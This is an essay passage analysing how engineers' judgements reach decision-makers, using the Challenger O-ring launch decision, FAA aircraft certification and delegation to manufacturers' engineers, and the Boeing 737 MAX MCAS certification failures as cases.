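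Vaughan's research also corrects the picture of engineers united against managers. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) reports that 15 working engineers took part in the conference and that the Commission called only the seven who opposed the launch. Boisjoly testified that no engineer at Thiokol had spoken in favour of launching, but some may have favoured it silently. He disliked Vaughan's explanation and told her, "You make us sound like puppets."

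### Would a better chart have stopped the launch?

Edward Tufte, a specialist in the display of data, blamed the charts. In his book *Visual Explanations*, which Robison and colleagues quote at length, he argued that the engineers had the right theory and the evidence for it but failed to show the connection. No chart compared temperature with damage across all the flights. The engineers also left out the flights without damage, whose temperatures were needed to tell whether cold mattered.

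Tufte drew the chart he thought the engineers should have sent. It plots each flight's damage score against temperature, with a score of 11 for the cold January flight and 4 for the warm October flight. He wrote that if they had shown this chart, "no one would have dared to risk the Challenger in such cold weather."

Robison and colleagues reply that the engineers could not have drawn this chart. They had calculated ring temperatures for only two of the flights. In September 1985, Boisjoly had asked for the air temperatures at all the launches, along with much other information, and had received none of it.

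They also argue that both of Tufte's axes are wrong. His damage score adds together erosion, heating and blow-by, but the engineers feared that a ring would not seal at all. His temperature axis uses ring temperatures for the two flights where the engineers had worked them out, and air temperatures for the rest. The two can differ a good deal. At the January 1985 launch, the air had warmed to 64°F while the rings were still at 53°F.

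Boisjoly was defending his own work, but the engineers' temperature chart supports these points, since it lists air and ring temperatures separately. His request for data excuses him less than it first appears to. Vaughan quotes him as saying that there was "no scramble to get temperature data" after the January flight, because nobody expected such cold again and temperature was one of many issues.

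Tufte was right that the flights without damage mattered, and Robison and colleagues accept that the presentation could have been better. They also concede that two flights are weak evidence for a trend, but think this evidence was enough for engineers whose rule was to avoid unusual risks. Tufte's criticism of the engineers fails because they did not have the temperature data that night. The criticism applies better to Thiokol and NASA, which had a year to collect it. He may still be right that a good chart would have changed minds, because it would have given NASA's managers the kind of evidence they were asking for.

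Little of what the engineers knew was tacit in the strict sense. They described the soot, measured its arcs and showed photographs of it. They had also put their worry about the seals in writing well before the accident. In a July 1985 memo, Boisjoly warned Lund of "a catastrophe of the highest order", although he did not mention cold. Vaughan points out that "catastrophe" was an official NASA category covering more than 700 shuttle parts, so the word alarmed insiders less than it did the Commission. But Boisjoly also wrote of his "honest and very real fear", which was not an official NASA term.

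Boisjoly found it hard to convey how much the difference between black and grey soot should count. He had taken the blackened joints apart, while most of his listeners had only a voice on the telephone and a faxed chart. Similarly, the Russians' published advice on greasing a thread gave the Glasgow physicists no sense of its importance. By contrast, nobody could have told NASA's managers the failure temperature they wanted, because nobody knew it.

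### What the launch paperwork contained

Boisjoly's judgement lost something each time somebody passed it on. Lund's chart reduced it to a limit of 53°F, which was easy to attack. After the private discussion, Thiokol's managers described temperature as a concern on which the data were inconclusive, and Kilminster signed and faxed a recommendation to launch. At about five the next morning, Marshall's director, William Lucas, heard that some people at Thiokol had raised a concern and that the matter was settled. The two most senior officials responsible for the launch heard nothing about it. Mulloy had spoken to one of them, Arnold Aldrich, late the night before about the ships that would recover the boosters. He testified that he did not mention the seals because the issue broke no launch rule and had been resolved at his level.

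The rules excluded measurements as well as opinions. On the morning of the launch, an ice inspection team recorded surface temperatures of about 25°F on one booster and 8°F near the bottom of the other. The team did not report these readings because no launch rule covered surface temperature.

Vaughan found that contradictory data also disappeared on the way up through the reviews before every flight. Thick packages of charts and day-long arguments at the lowest level shrank to two pages and ten minutes at the top. The booster project did not class O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it filed no anomaly reports, which might have shown the problem recurring from flight to flight.

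The Rogers Commission found no mention of the O-ring problems in the several inches of readiness papers for Challenger's last flight. Thiokol had signed its certificate on 9 January, long before the forecast of cold weather, so the certificate could not have covered the dispute about cold, but it could have covered a year of damaged seals.

NASA had officially listed the seals since 1982 as having no backup, and Mulloy had waived a restriction on flying with them six times in a row. Someone who found these facts through a wider search might have asked why Thiokol's final recommendation relied on the secondary ring. That ring did work as a backup for the first moments after ignition, but the engineers' central argument was that cold might delay sealing until those moments had passed.

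Lucas saw the final fax before the launch, but it did not mention that the engineers still objected. He testified that he would have opposed the launch if he had known that nearly all of them were against it. He said this with hindsight, a month after the disaster, but it fits what he had been told at the time. The clearest written sign of trouble was Lund's original chart, which Thiokol had faxed to both NASA centres that evening. Anyone who compared it with the final recommendation would have seen that the company had reversed its position within a few hours, but neither document reached the officials who gave the final approval.

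## How the US aviation regulator certifies aircraft it cannot fully assess

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) usually takes about five years to certify a new airliner, while Thiokol's engineers had one evening to defend their judgement of a single joint. But a modern airliner has more than a million parts.

Before airlines can carry passengers in a new design, the manufacturer needs a type certificate, which the FAA issues once it is satisfied that the basic design meets minimum safety standards. The manufacturer supplies plans, drawings, test reports and analyses, and builds a prototype for ground and flight tests. Mead (1993) told Congress in *Aircraft Certification*, testimony for the GAO, that the FAA had about 120 engineers and test pilots to certify new large airliners. They relied on about 1,300 of the manufacturers' own employees to approve tests and analyses for them.

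In 1990 a senior FAA official told a safety conference that the agency "does not and cannot serve as a guarantor of aviation safety". The sociologist John Downer quotes this remark and largely agrees with it. In *Watching the Watchmaker* (2009), he argues that FAA staff lack the tacit knowledge to judge a new aircraft for themselves, and that more money would not give it to them. Yet most airliners have turned out to be about as reliable as the FAA predicted, which is hard to explain if its staff cannot judge them.

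### Firing birds into an engine

One of the simpler parts of certification is checking that an engine can withstand a bird strike. Engineers run the engine at high power on a test stand and fire dead birds into it from a cannon.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Bird ingestion* rule, the largest engines must ingest one 3.65 kg bird at 200 knots (370 km/h), aimed at the most vulnerable exposed point on the first row of blades. The engine may lose all its thrust, but it must not endanger the aircraft, for example by throwing broken blades through its casing. In another test, which imitates a flock, an engine of the size used on the Airbus A320 must ingest one 1.15 kg bird and three to five 0.7 kg birds within about a second. It must then run for 20 minutes without a lasting loss of more than a quarter of its thrust.

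The file records a pass or a failure, but engineers have to make many judgements before they can fire a bird into an engine, including which point is the most vulnerable. The FAA's guidance *Bird Ingestion Certification Standards* (2023) tells manufacturers to identify a "critical impact parameter", meaning the stress, bending, twisting or other effect that will do the most damage. In most modern engines this is the stress on the front edge of a fan blade. But each blade cuts a slice from the bird, and a heavier or faster bird changes the size of the slice, which can move the greatest stress to the root of the blade. With some wide blades, the worst result may be that a blade twists in its socket and hits the one behind it.

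Firing a bird into an engine at a higher speed does not always make the test harder. Aircraft may fly at up to 250 knots below 10,000 feet, and critics wanted the FAA to test at that speed. The FAA replied that at 200 knots the blades cut the heaviest slice of the bird at the worst angle. According to Downer, the Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union, doubted that anyone had proved this. The FAA still considers 200 knots the best single speed for current designs, but now accepts that a higher speed may be more demanding for a particular engine. A manufacturer that can show this may test at the higher speed.

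Even the choice of test birds is open to dispute. Downer (2017) reports in *The Aviation Paradox* that testers use freshly killed birds because thawed ones have lost moisture. But Discover's *It's a Bird, It's a Plane, Now It's Just a Plane* reports that General Electric's GEnx engine passed a test in which technicians fired four thawed geese into it. The FAA also accepts artificial birds if they are similar to real ones in mass, shape, density and effect.

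Some of the judgements behind certification tests have turned out to matter. In January 2009 a US Airways A320 climbing out of New York hit a flock of Canada geese. The birds wrecked the cores of both engines, which lost thrust, and the aircraft came down on the Hudson River. The FAA's *Medium Flocking Bird Test at Climb Condition* (2023), a rule written in response, acknowledges that the existing flock test did not represent a climb. Engineers ran that test at full take-off power, which is ideal for testing the fan at the front of the engine but not the core, because a fast fan flings the remains of a bird outwards, away from the core. During a climb the fan turns more slowly and the aircraft flies faster, so more of the bird reaches the core.

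The A320's engines also had wider fan blades than the engines in service when the FAA introduced the flock test in 2000. A wide blade stays in contact with the bird for longer and throws it further outward. So as manufacturers widened their blades, the test became easier on the core, although its wording stayed the same. Under the 2023 rule, most new engines must also withstand a bird at 261 knots with the fan turning at its lowest climb speed.

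Little of this was tacit. The FAA and the pilots' union argued about speed in public documents, and an expert group could explain in writing why full power protected the core. But the word "passed" in a file conveys none of this, and a reader needs to know a good deal about engines to know to ask about it.

The FAA also learns much less from the test than it wants to know. In a notice about its review of the bird rules, the FAA gave the aim as no more than one multi-engine power loss per 100 million flights. A manufacturer cannot show such a low rate by firing a few birds into one engine.

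### The arithmetic of a billion hours

The same problem affects every critical part of the aircraft. The FAA requires each safety-critical system to run for an average of at least a billion hours between failures. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, and testing a thousand copies at once would still take 114 years. Even a test with no failures would leave some doubt. If failures come at random, a system that fails on average once every 500 million hours has about a one-in-seven chance of surviving a billion hours.

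Engineers therefore test the parts of a system and calculate the rest. Suppose a system has two identical parts and keeps working as long as either of them does, which is called redundancy. Each part fails on average once in 100,000 hours, which a manufacturer can check by running a few hundred copies for some months. If the two parts fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1/100,000 × 1/100,000, or 1 in 10 billion. By this calculation, the chance of failure is a tenth of what the FAA allows.

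Now suppose that 1% of failures disable both parts at once through a shared cause. If *p* is the chance that a part fails in a given hour and *c* is the share of failures that disable both, the chance of losing the whole system is roughly *p*² + *cp*. The first term is still 1 in 10 billion, but the second is 1 in 10 million. The system now misses the FAA's requirement by a factor of 100, and nearly all the risk comes from shared causes.

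To meet the requirement, the manufacturer would have to show that the redundant parts share no more than about one failure in 10,000. Engineers could only measure such a small share by observing at least 10,000 failures, which would take a billion hours of running at one failure per 100,000 hours, so they have to estimate the share by judgement. Downer (2009) argues more generally in *When Failure is an Option* that testing the parts together brings back the limit that engineers use redundancy to escape.

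Experienced engineers have sometimes judged badly. In 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 flew through volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and lost all four engines, though the crew later restarted them. The industry had thought losing all four engines so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. In 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded, and fragments cut all three hydraulic systems that moved the aircraft's controls, a failure the industry had considered impossible.

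Extra parts can add risk. Downer imagines an aircraft that needs only one working engine, but whose engines each have a one-in-ten chance of failing on any flight. One in ten of these failures is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With two engines, the chance of disaster is about 2.8% per flight. With four, it rises to about 3.9% because more engines might explode. Boeing used the same reasoning, with far smaller probabilities, to argue that its 777 was safer with two engines.

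Manufacturers try to make failures independent by having separate teams produce different designs or by keeping parts physically apart. In experiments, varied designs have proved safer than identical ones, but less safe than they would be if their failures were fully independent. People also disagree about how much separation is enough. When Boeing sought approval for the 747-400, American and European regulators had identically worded rules about separating backup wiring. The Europeans read theirs more strictly, and Boeing had to redesign the wiring late in certification.

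The calculation also leaves out most of what people do. The FAA assesses flight crews separately from aircraft, so if a pilot switches between two systems, the manufacturer does not have to prove that a switching device is reliable. Downer notes that this makes the proof easier without necessarily making the aircraft safer. In 1989 the pilots of a British Midland 737 shut down the wrong engine after the other failed, and 47 people died in the crash.

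### Delegating to the manufacturer's engineers

An engineer who works for the manufacturer usually decides whether two wires are far enough apart or whether a shared failure is rare enough to ignore. The FAA appoints such engineers as Designated Engineering Representatives, or designees, to approve tests and calculations on its behalf. Most have 15 to 20 years' experience and work on the aircraft they assess. The manufacturer nominates them and pays their salaries, while the FAA checks their qualifications and record, trains them and oversees their work. Congress first authorised the practice in the 1920s.

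Delegation grew quickly as aircraft became more complex. Mead reported that the number of designees working on new airliners rose from 299 in 1980 to 1,287 in 1992, while the number of FAA engineers and test pilots rose only from 89 to 117. There had been about three designees for each FAA employee, and now there were eleven. FAA staff estimated that they had delegated 70 to 75% of certification work in the early 1980s. By 1993, according to the GAO, the share was between 90 and 95%. (A later figure of about 13,400 designees, for 2004, is not comparable, because it includes people who test pilots and carry out medical examinations.)

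The FAA could not always make the most important decisions itself, although in principle it reserved them. The 747-400, for which Boeing sought approval in the late 1980s, had a flight management system that handled navigation and monitored other systems. An internal FAA study found that the agency's engineers "were not sufficiently familiar with the system" to contribute usefully to the test requirements or to check compliance. The engineers left approval of the entire system to Boeing's designees.

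Downer argues that outsiders will always have to rely on a system's engineers, who learn to judge it by working closely with it. The GAO found more ordinary causes for the FAA's reliance. Of the 12 FAA engineers who approved aircraft software in Seattle and Los Angeles, only one had attended a software course in the previous three financial years. Experienced staff were also leaving. In one Seattle branch, the share of engineers with at least six years' certification experience fell from 58% in 1987 to about 17% in 1993. The FAA had decided it needed 23 senior specialists to advise its staff, but it had authorised 11 posts and filled eight.

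Both explanations are probably partly right. A lack of software training is enough to explain why engineers struggle to assess software. But the FAA was already delegating most of the work before the new systems arrived, and it delegated the largest share in advanced computer systems and the smallest in familiar fields such as aircraft structures. A course would have helped FAA staff ask better questions, but it would not have given them the experience of engineers who had spent years building the system. The FAA could have hired such engineers, but it said it had trouble attracting them.

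The effects on safety are hard to measure. Between 1983 and 1992, investigators established the cause of 122 accidents that destroyed large airliners or damaged them beyond economic repair. They traced only 16 to a failure of the aircraft's design, systems or structure. Mead gave most of the credit to the manufacturers. He also described a Boeing 767 that crashed in Thailand in 1991, killing 223 people, after a device for slowing the aircraft on landing came on in flight. Investigators found that nobody had tested the effect of this at high speed, either in flight or in a wind tunnel. The American representative on the investigation thought the FAA had added little to the process in this case.

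The FAA accepted much of the criticism. According to the web page for GAO's *Aircraft Certification* (1993), the FAA issued guidance in 1995 and 1996 on which tasks its own staff must perform, when they should consult specialists and how they should oversee designees. By July 1996 it had hired two more specialists.

### Judging people in place of aircraft

If designees do nearly all the technical work, the FAA needs another way to contribute to safety. Downer argues that the FAA judges the people who assess the aircraft rather than the aircraft itself, which he calls second-order regulation.

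An aircraft could meet every written standard and still be unsafe, so someone has to judge what the test results mean. The people best able to judge them work for the manufacturer, and the public has good reason to doubt their independence. The FAA is independent but cannot make the technical judgements itself. It can find out which of the manufacturer's engineers are competent and honest, and rely on them. This replaces a hard technical question with a social question about whom to trust, which the FAA has a better chance of answering.

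To do this, FAA staff need what Collins and his colleague Robert Evans call interactional expertise, which is knowing a field well enough to talk with its specialists and weigh their claims. It doesn't require contributory expertise, the ability to do the specialists' work. Someone familiar with epidemiology in the 1970s would have known that its specialists agreed about smoking and lung cancer, even without being able to run a study. FAA staff negotiate with manufacturers throughout the design of an aircraft, and so learn which engineers have their colleagues' respect and which parts of the design worry people.

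Much of this reaches the FAA as gossip. Downer admits that gossip is neither objective nor verifiable, but thinks regulators rely on it heavily. A regulator at Britain's Ministry of Defence said that one organisation had some groups fit for safety-critical work and others "you wouldn't trust to program a fruit machine". Another, in the oil industry, asked contractors to consult the regulator before replacing key people. The Glasgow physicists who watched Checkhov at work trusted his measurements for similar reasons.

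In 1998 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, recommended that the FAA concentrate on the competence and integrity of design organisations and spend less effort looking for faults in particular designs.

Downer's evidence that the FAA already works like this is less convincing. He relies on a few anonymous engineers and on regulators in other fields, and does not count how often a bad reputation led the FAA to step in. He also cites a GAO finding that 43% of a sample of certification engineers had received little or no technical training directly related to certification, while many had taken courses in management and human relations. Downer thinks this fits an agency whose real work is judging people, but the FAA may simply have neglected technical training.

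Mead gives a better example. An FAA specialist heard from someone in the industry that Boeing's design for the 777 left out "crack stoppers", devices that keep cracks in the aircraft's skin from growing to a dangerous size. The specialist intervened and said that Boeing was reviewing its tests as a result. The FAA engineer responsible had not asked for a specialist's help because she believed there was no problem, so it was partly luck that the gossip reached someone who understood its importance.

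The GAO's figures on staff turnover are also a problem for Downer's account. A newcomer can study a technical manual but needs years to learn whose word to trust. More than half of the FAA engineers with primary responsibility for the 777 had never taken part in a major certification project. Boeing officials complained that they had to educate a new group of FAA staff on each project. Staff who relied on Boeing for their education were poorly placed to judge its engineers.

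### Capture and shared interests

An obvious objection is that the FAA is letting the industry regulate itself. Designees have to report problems to the FAA while a manufacturer pays their wages. The consumer campaigner Ralph Nader and his co-author Wesley Smith complained that the agency believed in an "honor system". Academics have also singled out the FAA as prone to regulatory capture, a regulator's drift towards serving the industry it oversees. One common cause of capture is relying on the industry for information, as the FAA clearly does.

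Several official inquiries into the designee system largely dismissed the worry. They argued mainly that manufacturers want safe aircraft as much as the FAA does. The DC-10's history supports this argument. After a series of accidents in the 1970s and 1980s, airlines cancelled options to buy it, and some advertised that they did not fly it. Few airlines bought its successor, and the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, eventually had to merge with Boeing. Engineers also have personal reasons to care about safety. One told Downer that everyone involved knew their own families would fly on the aircraft.

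Manufacturers' and regulators' shared interest in safety offers only limited protection. The DC-10's manufacturer lost business after the accidents, but engineers and managers make certification decisions when an accident still seems remote and the cost of delay is immediate. A company's future may depend on a new aircraft, giving it a strong reason to think that a doubtful part is good enough. As Downer notes, if manufacturers' interests were enough to keep aircraft safe, nobody would need the FAA to certify them. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX later made these limits harder to ignore.

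Downer nevertheless considers the criticism largely moot, because any regulator would need the manufacturers' knowledge. The FAA may have to rely on people who know the aircraft well, but that does not mean the manufacturer must nominate them, pay them or decide on their promotion. An engineer could have the same knowledge and more freedom to use it under a different arrangement. Nuclear regulators, for example, station their own resident inspectors at power plants. Doing the same would not give the FAA a designer's knowledge, but some of its staff could see the work for themselves.

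Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, raised a different objection, about who counts as an expert. She criticised Collins and Evans for giving so much authority to a field's recognised specialists. She argued that many disputes are really about "what is going to count as relevant knowledge in the first place". If a regulator listens only to insiders, it will also accept their view of which questions matter.

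Downer gives the example of aircraft cabins. By his account, people could survive the impact in about 80% of US airline accidents, and by some estimates fire, smoke or fumes cause three-quarters of the deaths in those accidents. Campaigners have therefore called for smoke hoods, sprinklers and backward-facing seats. Airlines have resisted because of the cost and the effect on customers. The FAA has found it hard to argue for such measures because it defines a safe aircraft as one that does not crash. Assessing designees better would not change this, because their expertise is in preventing crashes.

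Brian Wynne, a sociologist of science, argues that experts make such decisions through uncertain judgements in private, then describe them to the public as the result of following rules. The FAA has done this at times. After an airliner crashed in Florida in 1996, the head of the FAA told a Senate inquiry that when the FAA calls an airline safe, it is safe, and "There is no gray area." Wynne would prefer experts to admit the uncertainty and discuss it with the public.

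Downer is sympathetic to disclosure but notes that experts can make unpopular compromises more easily in private, and that engineers might speak less frankly about a colleague if their comments became part of a formal procedure. This is a difficulty for any attempt to improve second-order regulation through disclosure. The FAA could still tell the public how much it delegates, to whom and under what safeguards, without publishing engineers' opinions of one another.

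### The aviation paradox

Tests and calculations should not be enough to predict that a system will fail only once in a billion hours. Yet airlines have now flown many designs for long enough to check the FAA's predictions, which have usually been about right. Downer calls this the aviation paradox. Second-order regulation does not by itself explain it, because good engineers still have to work from imperfect tests and can all overlook the same thing, as they did with volcanic ash.

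He argues that the FAA relies much less on tests and calculations than its paperwork suggests. Manufacturers change their designs slowly, so each new airliner closely resembles earlier ones that have long records of performance in service. If the FAA is satisfied that the changes will do no harm, it can expect the new aircraft to be about as reliable as the old ones.

Manufacturers have given up commercial advantages to keep their designs stable. Electronic flight controls and composite materials were expected to save weight and therefore fuel, but manufacturers did not put them into airliners until air forces had used them for decades. The industry also investigates its accidents thoroughly and changes details in response, though the lessons stay useful only while new aircraft resemble old ones. In 1954 two De Havilland Comets broke up in flight because cracks had started at the corners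 of their square windows. Pressure tests had failed to reveal the weakness, and airliners have had rounded windows ever since.

The FAA reasoned from service records in the dispute over its new bird test. General Electric asked it to exempt the largest engines, because none had reportedly lost power between 1999 and 2009 after a bird entered the core. The FAA refused, partly because aircraft with engines of that size had made fewer than two million flights a year, compared with 12 to 20 million for aircraft with engines the size of the A320's. It did not think so few flights without a power loss could establish that the engines were safe.

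By that standard, nobody could have known much about Concorde. The supersonic airliner had a new wing shape, new alloys and an unusually high cruising altitude. Airlines flew only 14, which made about 50,000 flights between 1976 and 2003. None had a fatal accident until July 2000, when one crashed after taking off from Paris. One crash in 50,000 flights is a poor record for an airliner. Downer puts the number of Boeing 737 flights over the same period at about 232 million, so at Concorde's rate, 737s would have crashed more than 4,600 times.

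One accident is a weak basis for calculating a rate. Concorde's record is compatible with anything from about one crash in 9,000 flights to one in two million. Downer concludes that regulators were wrong about its safety, which is likely but not certain. His broader point is stronger, since Concorde flew too little for its record to confirm a prediction of very high reliability. Smaller incidents did give some warning of problems with the design. Himal Southasian's *The Concorde and the nuclear reactor* mentions four occasions between 1979 and 1981 when tyres burst during take-off.

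Nuclear reactors are in a similar position. About 400 were operating in 2011. If all of them had operated continuously for 60 years, they would have run for a combined total of around 210 million hours, about a fifth of the billion hours the FAA expects from one critical system on an aircraft. Reactors also differ from each other far more than airliners do. Some use pressurised water, others boiling water or gas, and each type has gone through several generations. Builders adapt each plant to local conditions such as the risk of earthquakes and floods.

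After the disasters at Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts stressed that other plants had different designs. That may be a fair defence of the other plants, but if a failure at one plant reveals little about the rest, so do years of safe operation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, therefore has to rely on tests and calculations, whereas the FAA only appears to rely on them.

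Downer goes further and argues that reactors are probably less reliable than official assessments predict, because mistakes hidden in a design's tests and calculations are likely to cause failures that nobody has allowed for. Uncertainty alone would not support this conclusion, since an uncertain estimate can be wrong in either direction. Fukushima's safety assessment contained hidden mistakes of this kind. It underestimated tsunamis and treated the backup generators as independent when one flood could disable them together. The engineers made the same kind of error as in the example of the two parts, but they had no long record of similar reactors to correct it.

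Using service records also requires judgement, because someone must decide whether a change is small enough for the old record to apply. The wider fan blades show that a seemingly modest improvement can easily change what an established test means. The FAA usually relies on the manufacturer's engineers for this decision too. Airliners' good safety record is therefore weaker evidence for delegation than it seems. It comes mostly from designs that changed slowly, so it cannot show how well the same engineers would judge a larger change.

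## The Boeing 737 MAX: when delegated certification failed

The Boeing 737 MAX seemed to be the kind of gradual change that suited the FAA's methods. It was the twelfth variant of an airliner dating from 1967, and the FAA approved it in March 2017 by amending the existing type certificate. By March 2019 two of the new aircraft had crashed within five months of each other, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, new software repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

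Several official inquiries have examined how this software got through certification. Specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities wrote the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) draws on about 600,000 pages of records and on whistleblowers. The Democratic staff who wrote it blamed Boeing and the FAA in much stronger terms than the 2019 review did, but the two reports agree on most of the facts about the software. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG) published a timeline of events in 2020 and a full audit in 2021.

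### What MCAS did and how it grew

The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, mounted in a different position, so it risked breaking the FAA's handling rules in tight turns at high speed. Boeing therefore added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a large adjustable surface on the tail. Pilots normally use the stabiliser to trim the aircraft, so that they do not have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column. MCAS used it to change how heavy the column felt, a use the regulations had never anticipated.

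During test flights, Boeing found that the aircraft also behaved unacceptably at low speed as it approached a stall, when the wings meet the air too steeply to produce enough lift. In March 2016 the company extended MCAS to cover these conditions. Control surfaces have less effect at low speed, so the software had to move the stabiliser further, and Boeing raised the limit for a single activation from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. Christopher Hart, who chaired the Joint Authorities Technical Review, said MCAS evolved from a relatively benign system into a much more aggressive one.

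MCAS relied on a sensor that measures the angle of attack, the angle at which the aircraft meets the oncoming air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but Boeing's design used only one at a time, even though much of aviation's safety analysis depends on redundancy. A false reading could make MCAS push the nose down in normal flight, and do so again after the pilots had corrected it. When the FAA (2021) reviewed the aircraft for its return to service, it listed the reliance on a single sensor and the repeated activation first among the safety issues.

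On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to cut the electrical power to the stabiliser. They landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention cutting the power. The next day a different crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019 another false reading set off MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after take-off with 157 people on board.

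### Four seconds to react

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake. It assumed that a pilot would recognise the problem in one second and take three more to respond. The stabiliser moved at 0.27 degrees per second, so in those four seconds it would move about 1.1 degrees, which a pilot should have been able to overcome. If the pilot took longer, the stabiliser would keep moving until it reached the 2.5-degree limit, about nine seconds after it started, and the process could then repeat.

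The four-second figure came from FAA guidance for test flights, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review found no study that supported it. The three-second reaction time goes back decades, to when crews constantly watched the autopilot. Test pilots also know which failure is coming and how to respond, whereas airline pilots on a routine flight do not expect anything to fail. A NASA study of working airline pilots had found substantially longer times, even for events the pilots expected.

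Boeing had its own evidence from 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation of the MCAS flight-control software in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic".

The safety assessment also used a questionable calculation. Boeing classed a false activation as "hazardous", so it had to show a probability of no more than 1 in 10 million. It multiplied the probability of a system failure by a 1-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in certain parts of its range of speeds and manoeuvres at the time. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 was then low enough. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the 1-in-1,000 figure came from guidance on choosing flight tests, and that using it in this way was not standard practice. The calculation also gave little protection against a bad sensor, which could set off MCAS in ordinary flight, as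 happened in both crashes.

### What reached the FAA

At an internal meeting in 2013, Boeing staff worried that emphasising MCAS as a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". They agreed to keep using the name MCAS internally but to describe it to outsiders as an addition to speed trim, a system that earlier 737s already had. A Boeing lawyer later told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that the team had decided to keep the name. The committee's staff replied that the lawyer had left out the decision to describe MCAS differently to outsiders.

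Boeing presented MCAS "briefly with limited details" in its first meetings with the FAA, according to the inspector general's timeline, quoted in The Columbian's *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS*. The FAA's staff had many other new features to look at and paid little attention to MCAS, which sounded like a modification of a familiar feature.

When Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, it did not update the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to describe the change. The Joint Authorities Technical Review also found that many of the MAX's certification documents were revisions of documents for the previous 737, and that the description of MCAS was spread over several of them. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard analysis, which arrived too late for the FAA to influence the design. The details, including important assumptions, stayed in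 Boeing's internal "coordination sheets". The review concluded that FAA engineers could not have learned from these filings which signals MCAS used or how far it could move the stabiliser.

Some people at the FAA knew about the redesign. Its test pilots took part in flights that the change affected, but they did not tell other offices. Courthouse News reports that certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training told the inspector general they had been unaware of the redesign. Shortly after the redesign, the training group let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manuals. The employee who approved the removal said nobody had mentioned the changes to the system, according to Insurance Journal (2020).

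By November 2016, Boeing employees were doing most of the certification work on the FAA's behalf. The FAA had delegated 79 of 91 tasks to Boeing, up from 28 of 87 in 2013. The delegated work included safety documents on MCAS that the FAA had at first kept for itself. *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight* (Gates, 2021) reports that the FAA relied on Boeing to say which changes were significant, so playing down a change could also affect who reviewed it.

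The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that FAA specialists would probably have demanded a separate review of this new use of the stabiliser if they had known the full details. That review would probably have found that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise the nose. This is easier to say after two crashes, but such reviews are meant to examine unfamiliar uses of major control surfaces.

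### From designees to a company-run organisation

The FAA had also changed how it delegated. Under the old system, each designee dealt regularly with an FAA contact who oversaw their work. In 2005 the FAA created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme, which took full effect in 2009. Under ODA, the FAA authorises a company, and the company appoints and manages the employees who act for the FAA. Boeing had about 1,500 of these employees, known at the time as authorised representatives. The FAA wanted its technical experts to receive fewer enquiries, so Boeing managers and advisers now acted as intermediaries between those experts and the representatives.

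If the FAA really regulates by judging people, as Downer argues, this was a serious loss. Its staff can work out whom to trust only if they meet the manufacturer's engineers and hear their doubts. Under Boeing's procedures, representatives with a concern first had to try to settle it inside the company. They could contact the FAA directly only to understand one of its documented methods, and they had to submit a summary of the conversation to Boeing's ODA unit. These rules would have discouraged most representatives from passing on gossip.

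FAA staff could not have known so many people well in any case. The office that oversaw Boeing had 45 employees, 24 of them engineers, or about 62 representatives for each engineer. In 1992 there had been eleven designees for each FAA engineer or test pilot, though the figures are not strictly comparable because other FAA offices also worked on the MAX. The inspector general had already warned that ODA greatly reduced the FAA's role in approving the individuals who acted on its behalf.

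In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the Boeing representatives who answered reported undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. An engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that designees under the old one expected to lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, and that this check was gone.

The best evidence that ODA blocked a warning comes from 2016. After a Boeing test pilot had trouble with repeated activations of MCAS, a representative questioned whether pilots could counteract them. Boeing concluded that there was "No real requirement violation" and made minor adjustments. A representative also asked how false sensor readings would affect MCAS, but colleagues largely dismissed the question. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, neither concern reached the FAA, though together they described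 what went wrong in both crashes. A designee who spoke regularly to someone at the FAA might well have mentioned them.

Other episodes fit the argument less well. A representative agreed to the 2013 plan to play down MCAS, and there is no sign that this person wanted to tell the FAA. Several representatives knew of the ten-second simulator result and did not report it, apparently because no rule required them to. The FAA's own test pilots learned of the redesign without ODA's help, but the news went no further. FAA managers also overruled their own specialists on the protection of the MAX's rudder cables, so better information would not always have changed a decision.

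The old system had weaknesses too, as the FAA's dependence on designees for the 747-400 had shown. No inquiry compared similar projects under the two systems. The Joint Authorities Technical Review took no position on whether the FAA should keep ODA, and said that extensive delegation is not inherently unsafe if the FAA stays sufficiently involved. The Department of Transportation OIG found in its 2021 audit that ODA did not make Boeing's representatives independent enough. ODA probably removed one chance to catch the problem, but it did not cause Boeing to design MCAS around one sensor or to describe it as a minor addition.

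### How much of it was tacit?

Hardly any of the missing information was tacit. Boeing's engineers knew how fast and how far MCAS could move the stabiliser, and that it depended on one sensor. They had recorded the simulator result in a coordination sheet.

The best candidate for tacit knowledge is a sense of how airline crews behave when surprised. Airline pilots may have a better feel for this than test pilots, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review thought the FAA's certification and operations staff had probably talked to each other too little. But researchers can measure reaction times, and NASA already had, while Boeing and the FAA were relying on an old assumption that neither had checked.

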